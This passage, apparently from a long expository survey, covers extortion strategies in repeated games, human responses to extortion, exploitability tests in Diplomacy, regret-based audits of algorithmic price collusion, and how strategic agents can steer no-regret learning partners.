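Critics of the extortion argument reply that extortion strategies are unlikely to last. Adami and Hintze tested this with evolutionary models, in which strategies that earn more leave more copies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare newcomer can do better in a population that already uses it. Extortion strategies are not stable because they do badly against each other. Neither extortioner resumes cooperation after mutual defection, so both end up with a payoff of 1. A lone cooperator among factor-3 extortioners gets 1.91 and can spread.

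Adami and Hintze also studied a related strategy that fixes the partner's payoff at 2. It beats Pavlov, also called win-stay-lose-shift, in every direct match, scoring about 2.45 to Pavlov's 2. But two Pavlov players get 3 each when they play each other, and in the models Pavlov drove the other strategy to extinction whatever their starting shares of the population. Tournaments show the same pattern. In one that Wang and Lin describe, a factor-2 extortioner won more matches than any strategy except always-defect but had the second-lowest average payoff.

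There are exceptions. Adami and Hintze found that players who can recognise their own kind can cooperate with each other and use a zero-determinant strategy on everyone else. In their example, such a group takes over from unconditional defectors if it starts as more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, since other players can evolve to counter the recognition.

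Extortion also does well between two separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slower side gets the larger share because it doesn't give way. An agent with a fixed strategy is in much the same position as the host when its partners adapt to it.

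Evolutionary instability is a reason to expect fewer extortioners in some settings, but it doesn't reduce what an extortioner takes from the partners it meets or change the extortioner's score.

### How people respond to extortion

The other part of the reply is that people fight back. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. The payoffs were those of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, with each point worth ten euro cents.

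The program used one of four zero-determinant strategies. Two were extortionate, and the stronger one had an extortion factor of 3. The other two were generous, so the program never got more than its partner in the long run. Theory predicts that players who care only about money will cooperate fully with all four, because this maximises their earnings.

The students didn't do this. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Against extortionate programs, it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 playing generous programs.

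The extortionate programs still earned more than their human partners, as the theory requires, but less than the generous programs did. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 cents per round, about half of the 37.3 cents it would have earned with a fully cooperative partner, while the strongly generous program averaged 23.7. Across all four strategies, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

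The students also lost money by resisting. Cooperating 10% less often with the strong extortioner reduced its payoff by 2.9 cents per round and the student's own by 1.1 cents. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret this as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Slow learning could instead explain the resistance, since the programs' moves were partly random and hard to predict, but the students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives to cooperate.

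This is good evidence that extortion can be unprofitable against people, but it doesn't support treating a low score as reassuring. Students who faced strong extortion took home an average of €17.65, including a €10 attendance fee, while those who faced strong generosity took home €26.78. Excluding the fee, they earned about 13 cents and 28 cents per round. By punishing the extortioner, students lowered its earnings but didn't make up their own losses, and they earned less than the 19 cents per round they could have had by giving in.

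The worst-case measure ranks the strong extortioner above the strongly generous program, but the students earned more than twice as much with the generous program, which also earned more for itself. The extortioner has no long-run shortfall from its security level of 10 cents. The generous program sometimes cooperates even after its partner has defected. Against a partner who always defects, it would cooperate in 4 of every 13 rounds and earn nothing in those rounds, so its shortfall is about 3 cents.

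People's resistance to extortion depends on the circumstances, and much of the later evidence comes from people playing each other. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

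Unequal power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the players in the stronger position could have a partner replaced. Thirteen of them behaved as extortioners and 16 did not. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, and the non-extortioners averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners averaged only 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the non-extortioners' partners, even though they cooperated no less.

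Rewards from outside the game can have a similar effect. Players in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* could receive a €10 bonus on top of their game earnings. Those who behaved like extortioners earned less than generous players when there was no bonus, but extortion was profitable when there was one. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative towards the end.

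People may even want an extortioner on their own side. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes groups that elected representatives to deal with other groups. Voters favoured representatives who mainly pursued their own group's success. The proposed explanation is that such a representative gets the other groups to cover what its own group doesn't contribute.

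A partner has a better defence than plain refusal if the extortioner is trying to earn more. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which a higher extortion factor reduces the extortioner's own payoff. An extortioner that adjusts its strategy to maximise its payoff then moves towards a factor of 1, which is fair. The defence requires the partner to keep its strategy fixed while the extortioner adapts. An agent whose strategy never changes will go on extorting regardless.

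### Low scores through collective punishment

The agents under evaluation can also punish the exploiter, which can give them a low score. The DeepMind paper *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) raises this possibility for the seven-player board game. Like the test of SearchBot, its test sets one exploiter against six copies of the same agent.

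The exploiter cannot compute an exact best response, because players have between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of moves per turn. Instead, it samples a limited number of candidate moves, plays each against sampled moves of the other six players, and keeps the one with the best estimated result. A few-shot version of the test gives the exploiter only a few samples of the agents' behaviour. The researchers included it because people could exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after a few games.

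They warn that an agent can get a low few-shot score without being strong at the game. In their example, all the agents in a population play moves fixed in advance and join forces against anyone who deviates. The lone exploiter does badly because six players turn on it, so the measured exploitability is low.

Suppose seven players each choose left or right every turn. If exactly one player differs from the other six, that player gives one point to each of them. Otherwise, nobody gains or loses points. Six of the players are copies of an agent that always chooses left. The seventh player's best reply is also left, which wins nothing, so the six have an exploitability of zero. A newcomer in the seventh place who tosses a coin loses 3 points per turn on average, and one who keeps choosing right, as everybody did in its previous group, loses 6.

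The choice of left is arbitrary, and the copies need no skill to enforce it. Despite its score, a single copy would be the one to lose if it were placed among six players who choose right.

Anthony and colleagues don't report that their agents behaved like this, but their results show how little the few-shot score measures of an agent's other dealings. Training reduced few-shot exploitability, but the strongest exploiters still won 48% afterward, compared with an even share of about 14%. In games among themselves, the trained agents were also less often at peace with the powers within their reach than the imitation-trained agents they started from.

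DipNet, the older bot that imitates human players, averaged 14.2% in games against six copies of itself, but 0.8% as the lone outsider among six agents trained by the researchers' best method. Part of that drop reflects stronger opponents, and it is a success in terms of playing strength, which the researchers were measuring. The exploitability test does not measure DipNet's result, because it replaces the outsider with an exploiter built to do as well as possible.

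## Regret audits of pricing algorithms and the prices customers pay

When two shops compete on price, economists usually model the shops as the players and the customers only as a rule that turns prices into sales. NashConv adds up what the players could gain, so it leaves out customers, however much they pay.

This omission matters for a proposal to audit pricing algorithms. The audit clears a seller of collusion if the seller's prices were close to a best response. The proposal is the clearest case of researchers using a best-response test to judge an agent's conduct.

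### Regret is the seller's own missed profit

Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best alternative of a stated kind, judged after the fact. In the simplest version, the alternative is one fixed action for the whole period. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines the regret per round over n rounds as

regret = (payoff of the best single action − payoff actually earned) / n.

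Researchers call a learning algorithm "no-regret" if this average shrinks to zero over time, whatever the other players do.

A seller's regret is its own term in the NashConv sum, calculated from a record of play. If two sellers each keep drawing prices independently from a fixed distribution, their average regrets add up to the NashConv of that pair of strategies. An exploitability test looks for the opponent's best strategy against a fixed agent, while a regret calculation looks for the agent's best alternative against the opponents' recorded moves.

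Neither calculation includes the customer. Suppose a monopolist has no costs and every customer will pay up to 1. If it charges 1, it could not have earned more, so its regret is zero and its customers get no benefit from the trade. If it charges 0.50, its regret is 0.50 per sale, and each customer is better off by that amount.

### How the audit works

Courts currently read the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, as generally requiring evidence of an express agreement, but pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices without one. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, two learning algorithms programmed only to maximise their own profits learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. A study of German petrol stations found that prices rose substantially after both firms in a duopoly switched to algorithmic pricing.

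*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing the data that a seller's algorithm records while in use, rather than its source code or its responses to test inputs. The paper argues that reading source code is expensive, can expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. It adds that test inputs cover only a small share of what the algorithm will meet in the market, and that a firm could hide collusion from the test, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

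Under the audit, a seller is not colluding if it approximately best responds to its competitive environment. In one example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20 per unit, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The sellers would earn more in total at 0.60 and 0.66, but either could then gain by cutting its own price. Colluding sellers forgo this gain, so it appears in their records as regret.

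The audit uses a demanding kind of regret, called calibrated regret or swap regret. It measures how much more the seller would have earned with the best rule of the form "whenever you charged this price, charge that one instead". Hartline and colleagues define non-collusion as calibrated regret that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. Since real records are finite, the audit tests whether the regret is below a threshold, as follows:

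1. In each round, the seller records the probability of each price it might have posted, the price it drew and the resulting sales.
2. The auditor estimates what other prices would have sold by weighting each observation by its rarity. If the seller posts a price with probability 5%, sales at that price count 20 times.
3. The auditor calculates the regret for every production cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure. This gives the seller the benefit of the doubt about its costs.
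4. The auditor adds a margin of error and passes the seller if the total is at most twice the target level.

The original audit requires the seller to give every price some chance in every round, because the auditor cannot estimate sales at a price that is never posted. A seller can comply by occasionally posting a random price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) replaces this requirement with the worst-case assumption that an unposted price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller might have posted.

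The guarantee requires a lot of data. The formula in both papers gives about 170 billion rounds for ten price levels up to 1, a target regret of 0.01, at least a 1% chance of choosing each price, and 95% confidence. Fewer rounds may be enough, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But the 2025 paper acknowledges that the bound is large and recommends the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

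### Why the audit needs calibrated regret

Best-in-hindsight regret, also called external regret, is the weaker alternative. It compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller can pass this test.

Suppose the first seller in their example can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.50, who make up a quarter of all buyers. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while the second seller charges everyone 0.66. Under the example's assumptions, the first seller earns 0.020 per arriving buyer from the low-value group and 0.158 from the rest, for a total of 0.178. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned it 0.177, so the seller's best-in-hindsight regret is slightly negative.

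Calibrated regret is calculated separately for each price the seller charged. If the seller had kept the 0.30 price but charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, it would have earned 0.191, so its calibrated regret is at least 0.013. The single-price comparison did not show this regret because the profit from recognising low-value buyers offset the profit lost by not competing for the others.

The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues is a stronger reason to reject the weaker test, because it applies even when neither seller has private information. It concerns "mean-based" learners, which almost never post a price that would have earned much less in total so far than another price. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

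A rival can influence the learner by shaping its past results. If the rival charges high prices for long enough, a high price looks best on those results, and the learner can keep charging it for some time after the rival lowers its own. Best-in-hindsight regret is also a single total for the whole period, so extra profit in some rounds can offset missed profit in others.

The paper's theorem describes a market in which a rival exploits a mean-based learner's pricing rule to keep both prices above equilibrium for a constant fraction of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, an outcome where no seller can gain by replacing any price it posts with another. Yet both have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, so an audit based on that measure would clear them.

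If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, the record of prices approaches a correlated equilibrium, so two sellers who both meet this stricter standard cannot keep earning more than any such equilibrium allows.

### Passing with an inflated cost

The 2024 paper acknowledges that sellers can charge high prices and still pass the audit by acting as if their costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would lead them to lower their prices. The 2025 paper shows by simulation that the first behavior can occur without anyone lying about costs.

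The researchers simulated two sellers with the same costs as before, 0.10 and 0.20, that set prices using Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how valuable each price is. Each algorithm used its seller's true cost, and the sellers competed for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. The prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.10, but at about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the auditor considers 0.30 plausible. When the rival charges 0.65, a price of 0.60 is the best choice for a seller whose cost is about 0.26, so the record looks like honest competition by a less efficient firm. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating which costs are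 reasonable in the market and note that regulators could require third-party pricing software to log the costs sellers enter.

The example also lets us compare the seller's regret with the buyers' loss. The prices and profits in this table come from the simulation paper, and the other two rows follow from its assumptions about buyers. Buyer surplus is the value of what buyers get minus what they pay, averaged over all arriving buyers.

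| | Equilibrium | Usual Q-learning outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.60 and 0.65 |
| Sellers' profits per round | 0.159 and 0.114 | 0.169 and 0.122 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 27.5% | 39% |
| Buyer surplus per round | 0.191 | 0.124 |

Buyers lose 0.067 per round, almost four times the sellers' combined gain of 0.018. With the rival's price held at 0.65, the first seller could have earned only about 0.006 more per round by charging 0.50. Even an auditor with perfect information about costs and demand would therefore find a missed profit only about one-eleventh the size of the buyers' loss.

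The audit is designed to separate collusion from competition, not to measure that loss. It would also pass a seller charging the equilibrium price of 0.50, which is five times that seller's cost. Customers pay that margin even if a regulator has good reasons to leave it alone.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the common view among economists that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments. On that view, if prices are high and no seller is threatening another, some seller must be failing to maximise its profit.

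The basic model has two sellers with no production costs. In each round, both sellers pick a price from 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, where k is at least 20. One buyer then buys one unit from the cheaper seller, whatever the price, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. The average price paid therefore equals the sum of the sellers' average payoffs. A monopolist would charge 1, because the buyer would still buy at that price.

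In a single round, competition drives the price almost to zero. If both sellers charge the same price of 3/k or more, either can gain by cutting its price one step and taking the whole sale. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend this argument to random prices and prove that no Nash equilibrium of the single round includes a price above 2/k. With k = 100 price levels, the competitive price is at most 0.02.

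Suppose one seller, the learner, uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the kind that satisfies the audit's standard. The other seller draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the learner does, so it can't threaten anyone.

Suppose first that the non-reacting seller picks its price uniformly at random. If the price levels are close together, a learner who charges p makes the sale with probability about 1 − p and earns about p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.50, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25 per round. The random seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.50 and earns 0.125 per round. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

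The learner charges 0.50 because its rival's prices are often high. Undercutting every possible price would win every sale but earn almost nothing, so the learner earns more at 0.50, even though it loses half the sales.

The paper's formal bound is much lower, but it holds against any no-regret learner. The random seller earns at least 6/625 per round, or just under 0.01, which exceeds the competitive ceiling of 2/k only when there are more than 208 price levels. The high prices persist whenever the second seller does at least as well as it would with random pricing. The learner benefits too. If the second seller averages c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 by charging c/2 throughout, so a no-regret algorithm must earn about that much or more.

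### The most profitable fixed distribution

The non-reacting seller can do better than uniform pricing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically that, for up to 200 price levels, the best fixed distribution gives each seller about 1/e (0.37) per round, so the buyer pays about 2/e (0.74). They have not proved this for every number of price levels, but a calculation with continuous prices gives the same result and explains it.

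The non-reacting seller can choose its price distribution so that its price exceeds p with probability a/p, for every p between a and 1. If the learner charges p, it earns p × a/p = a on average, so every price in the range is equally profitable for it. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes prices near 1 the most profitable, and the learner then charges almost 1. The non-reacting seller makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, and its average payoff is a × ln(1/a). This is highest when a = 1/e, and both sellers then earn 1/e.

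Neither seller can gain much by changing its algorithm. Against a rival that always uses the same distribution, a seller does best by playing a best response in every round, and the learner ends up doing this in nearly every round. The non-reacting seller can't do much better either, because no opponent can earn more against a no-swap-regret learner than it would with the best fixed distribution. The two algorithms therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium, even when each seller may switch to any pricing algorithm. If each seller's strategy is its choice of algorithm, NashConv per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, but the buyer still pays about three quarters of the monopoly price.

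The simple model has two sellers who see each other's price distributions and a buyer who never refuses to buy. The paper extends the results to a market where the higher-priced seller still makes some sales, if buyers are sensitive enough to price. The numbers are enough to disprove the general claim that high prices require either a threat or a mistake, though they are not estimates for any real market.

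### Whether the audit would catch it

Hartline and colleagues responded to this result in 2025. They accept that a seller with vanishing calibrated regret can end up with high prices, but they argue that the seller manipulating it would fail the audit. The case with 100 price levels supports their argument. The learner charges about 0.98, and against those prices the non-reacting seller could have charged 0.97 in every round, won every sale and earned 0.97 per round instead of about 0.37. Its regret is therefore large, at about 0.6 per round.

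The same seller has almost nothing to gain in the actual game. If it charged 0.97 in every round, the learner would soon undercut it. The audit counts the extra profit as available because it keeps the learner's recorded prices fixed.

The audit leaves out rivals' reactions deliberately. The 2024 paper by Hartline and colleagues discusses algorithms that take these reactions into account, and it classifies the additional high-price outcomes they can reach as collusion. There is a good argument for this, since punishment also works through rivals' reactions. A cartel member that keeps its price high because the others would retaliate is maximising its profit, so an audit that allowed for retaliation would have to clear it.

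The opposing argument is that a firm can hardly avoid considering how its competitors will respond. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how a court could require a firm to ignore its competitors' probable responses when setting prices. The audit imposes roughly that requirement. A seller would violate it by maximizing its profit, even if it drew its prices from a fixed distribution and made no agreement or threat.

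The two groups agree on more than this suggests. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover the high prices. They also stress that competitive prices are guaranteed only if both sellers have vanishing swap regret. Hartline's 2026 review still bases the case for regulating algorithmic collusion on no-regret guarantees and on the resistance of no-swap-regret algorithms to manipulation.

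The auditors have shown that their standard restrains prices if every seller meets it at its true cost. The counterexample shows that customers don't get this protection when only one seller passes. In the equilibrium with a fixed distribution, the learner passes the audit, yet its customers pay the most. It makes about 37% of the sales at a price close to 1, while the other seller, which fails, makes the rest at an average price of about 0.58.

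## How a strategic agent can steer a partner that learns

In the pricing model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller's fixed random prices led a learning rival to charge almost the monopoly price. This is steering, which means acting to influence what a partner learns. Machine-learning researchers usually call it opponent shaping. Exploitability tests don't measure it because they use a best responder as the opponent, which can fare very differently from a partner that learns as it goes.

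### Best responders and learners

The exploiter in a test may be a learning program, but the score includes only the payoff of its finished strategy. A partner in an ordinary interaction also gets the payoffs of the rounds it spends learning what works.

In rock-paper-scissors with the forfeit action, a newcomer might begin by trying all four actions equally often. It would then lose a quarter of a point per round to the uniform player until it learned to stop forfeiting. An exploiter in training would lose the same points, but the evaluator discards them.

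Good learning algorithms limit such losses. One of the most common is exponential weights, which gives each action a weight that grows with the payoff it would have earned so far, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. A bound in Hartline's review implies that, whatever the opponent does in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a well-tuned version has an expected total loss of at most about 133 points over 1,000 rounds and about 1,326 over 100,000. The limit on the total loss grows tenfold even though the limit per round falls from 0.13 to 0.013 points.

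Some partners never find the best response. A partner with the same limitations as the chess exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained would have kept losing to the later versions of their agent.

Freezing the agent also hides any change in its behaviour. An agent can treat its partner well at first and badly later, and a snapshot captures only one of these phases.

### Mean-based learners and the Stackelberg value

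In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how much a player can gain by planning around a partner's learning algorithm. They call the planner the optimiser and the partner the learner.

Exponential weights is a mean-based algorithm. In the audit research, a rival could lead algorithms of this type to high prices. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the exact definition of "mean-based". At each point in a game of T rounds, an action's total is what it would have earned if played in every round so far. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if, whenever one action's total is more than γT below another's, the algorithm plays the action with the lower total with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if this holds for some γ that shrinks to zero as T grows.

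An optimiser that knows the learner's payoffs can track these totals, use them to predict the learner's next action, and change them through its own play.

The benchmark for the optimiser's success is its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by announcing a strategy and sticking to it while the learner plays a best response. The strategy may be randomised, and the learner breaks ties in the optimiser's favour. The Stackelberg value is at least as high as the optimiser's payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

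Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. In every round, the optimiser plays the strategy it would have announced, adjusted slightly to break ties, and the learner finds the best response from experience. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

An optimiser can beat the Stackelberg value only with a strategy that changes over time, and only in some games. In a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner gets at least its share of the game's value, minus its regret, so in the long run the optimiser cannot average more than its own share, which is its Stackelberg value. The optimiser also cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run when the learner has only two actions. Long-run profits above that value therefore require a game that is not constant-sum,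 and such games have no agreed exploitability score for a single agent.

### A game in which steering pays

Deng and colleagues give an example in which the learner has three actions. The first number in each cell is the optimiser's payoff and the second is the learner's. The 0.01 stands for a small positive number that depends on γ in the proof.

| Optimiser plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
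|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser earns 2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which earns the optimiser −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right, and always 0 when the learner plays Left. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

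Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far, which is a simplified version of mean-based learning. The table shows what each action would have earned in total by certain points.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
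| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right |
| 999 | −494 | −1 | 0 | Right |

In the first half, Left looks best to the learner and Mid builds up a large deficit. After the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn the learner 1 per round, but at that rate its deficit takes the whole second half to make up. The optimiser gets 2 in each of the last 495 rounds, for a total of 990, which averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

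A real algorithm would shift between actions gradually and would need far more than 1,000 rounds to respond to a lead as small as Left's. The proof accounts for this by considering longer and longer games, in which the optimiser's average approaches 1.

The learner wins 5 points in the first half, loses them in the next five rounds and gets nothing after that, so it ends with 0. It has no best-in-hindsight regret, because playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned 0 and playing Left throughout would have lost 495. Only its swap regret reflects the missed payoff, since it would have earned 495 more by playing Mid whenever it played Right.

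Whether the learner has lost anything depends on which outcome its payoff is compared with. This table gives average payoffs per round, including those of two Nash equilibria of the single-round game.

| Case | Optimiser | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Steered learner | 0.99 | 0 |
| Stackelberg outcome, with the learner playing Right | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium at Top and Left | 0 | 0.01 |
| Equilibrium at Bottom and Mid | −2 | 1 |
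| Best response to the optimiser's schedule | −1 | 0.505 |

The optimiser's gain is a poor measure of the learner's loss against either baseline. Compared with the Stackelberg outcome, the optimiser gains almost 1 per round and the learner loses nothing. Compared with the equilibrium at Bottom and Mid, the optimiser gains almost 3 and the learner loses 1.

An exploitability test would not detect this steering. If the evaluator froze the optimiser in the first half, the optimiser would always play Top, and the exploiter would learn to play Left. If the evaluator froze it in the second half, the exploiter would learn to play Mid. The optimiser makes all its profit when the learner plays Right, which the trained exploiter would not do in either test.

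The evaluator could instead give the exploiter the whole 1,000-round schedule. The exploiter would then play Left followed by Mid, and the optimiser would average −1, so it would look easy to exploit. The worst-case measure doesn't help, because Mid leaves the optimiser with −2 whichever row it plays. The optimiser's security level is therefore −2, and every strategy it could use has a shortfall of zero.

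### A seller that lures a learning buyer

The learner's loss is easier to see when a seller faces a learning buyer. In the model of Braverman and colleagues, the seller offers one item per round, and the buyer's value for it varies at random. The buyer keeps a separate mean-based record for each value and uses that record to decide what to bid.

In their example, the buyer values the item at 1/4 in half of the rounds, on average. In the remaining rounds, values of 1/2 and 1 are equally likely, so the average value over all rounds is 1/2. A seller who posts the same price every round can earn at most 1/4 per round on average.

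The seller does better with just two possible bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. The buyer responds as follows:

- When the item is worth 1, the buyer bids 1 throughout, since it never pays more than the item is worth.
- When the item is worth 1/2, bidding 1 gains the buyer 1/2 per round in the first half and loses it 1/2 per round in the second. The total stays above zero until the very end, so the buyer keeps overpaying and finishes with nothing.
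- When the item is worth 1/4, the gain is 1/4 per round and the later loss is 3/4. The buyer uses up its earlier gains by two thirds of the way through the game and then stops bidding.

The seller earns 1/3 per round on average. With more possible bids, each attractive at first and expensive later, the seller can earn more. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller can time these changes so that the buyer takes the item in every round and ends up with almost no benefit. The seller's revenue then approaches the item's full average value. The seller can fix the scheme in advance, and it works for any distribution of the buyer's values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

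The table shows the results for the example, which follow from the paper's assumptions. The buyer's surplus is the value of the items it gets minus what it pays.

| Seller's method | Seller's revenue per round | Buyer's surplus per round |
|---|---|---|
| Constant price of 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Constant price of 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Constant price of 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Free at first, then a price of 1 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
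| Full extraction | almost 0.50 | almost 0 |

A buyer who knew the plan would take the free items and leave halfway through with a surplus of 0.25, and the seller would earn nothing. The luring seller does worse than a seller who posts a constant price when judged by payoff against a best-responding buyer, although it takes more from a buyer who learns.

Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay more than the item is worth looks irrational only to someone who knows how the example works. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are the new norm or a temporary anomaly. They also cite a study of bidding on Bing, which found that most advertisers' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning.

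The scheme is also less realistic because it needs a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth to it, which a bidder has no reason to do in common auction formats. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still use a first-price auction with a minimum bid that falls over time. In the example, the minimum is 1/2 for the first third of the game and 1/4 after that. The buyer with a value of 1 keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because that bid has the higher total payoff so far. The seller earns 0.29 per round and the buyer keeps 0.17. The buyer is worse off than with a constant price of 1/4, but both sides are better off than with a constant price of 1/2.

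Steering can help the learner in other settings too. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who pays a worker a share of the proceeds when a project succeeds. If the worker learns, the employer's best plan is to offer a fixed share for a time and then cut it to zero. The paper shows that, even with the cut, this plan can leave both better off than under the best constant contract.

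### What protects a learner, and from what

Hartline calls an algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an optimiser playing against it can keep earning more than the optimiser's Stackelberg value. Mean-based algorithms are manipulable, but no-swap-regret algorithms, which meet the standard used in the pricing audit, are not.

The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner's swap regret is close to zero, its action in each group is nearly a best response to the optimiser's average play in that group. The optimiser can't earn more than its Stackelberg value when the learner best-responds to its strategy, so it can't average much more than that in any group.

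In the game with Top and Bottom, such a learner would keep a separate record for the rounds in which it played Right. Hartline points out that this record would favour Mid at once, because it leaves out the first half of the game, when Mid did badly.

Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an algorithm can incur a total swap regret of R, there is a game in which an optimiser earns at least R/2 more than its Stackelberg value would give it.

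A learner that minimises swap regret can take many rounds to limit the leader to its Stackelberg value. In an example of Hartline's, the leader gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets a small amount, say 0.01, for answering Up with Right, and 0 otherwise. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best response to Up is always Right. But if the leader plays Up and the learner plays Left half the time, the learner loses only 0.005 per round on average, while the leader gains 0.5, which is 100 times as much. If the learner's algorithm allows for payoffs of up to 1, the bound in Hartline's review guarantees a swap regret this low only after about 220,000 rounds.

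Learners with private information need a stronger guarantee. Mansour and colleagues show that an optimiser can still beat its benchmark even when the learner keeps swap regret low separately for each piece of private information, such as each value a buyer might have. Braverman and colleagues modify the buyer's algorithm so that it also compares its results with how it bid when its value was lower. In the luring example, if the buyer with a value of 1/2 had stopped when the buyer with a value of 1/4 did, it would have kept 1/6 per round instead of nothing. If the buyer uses the modified algorithm, the seller can't earn more in the long run than it would from the best constant price.

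This cap limits the seller's revenue but not the buyer's loss. In the example, the cap is 0.25 per round. Constant prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all earn the seller that amount, but they leave the buyer with a surplus of 0.25, 0.125 and 0, respectively. A seller could therefore charge 1 in every round, eliminating the buyer's surplus, without beating the benchmark.

The Stackelberg cap doesn't generally protect the learner, since the Stackelberg outcome may be bad for it. Ordinary no-regret learning guarantees the learner roughly its security level in the long run, but low swap regret doesn't ensure that the optimiser leaves it any good choices.

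A stronger regret guarantee can leave the learner worse off. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, found games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent never does better, and sometimes does worse, by using a no-swap-regret algorithm instead of an ordinary no-regret one. They also show that if both players use no-swap-regret algorithms in a game where every equilibrium involves randomising, then in almost all cases at least one of them could earn substantially more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy.

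### Several learners at once

The protection can also fail when one optimiser faces several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace whose owner deals with many sellers, each running its own algorithm.

In one counterexample, an optimiser and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner gets a payoff of 1 if its choice matches the optimiser's, and the optimiser gets a payoff of 1 if the two learners choose differently. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm but randomise independently.

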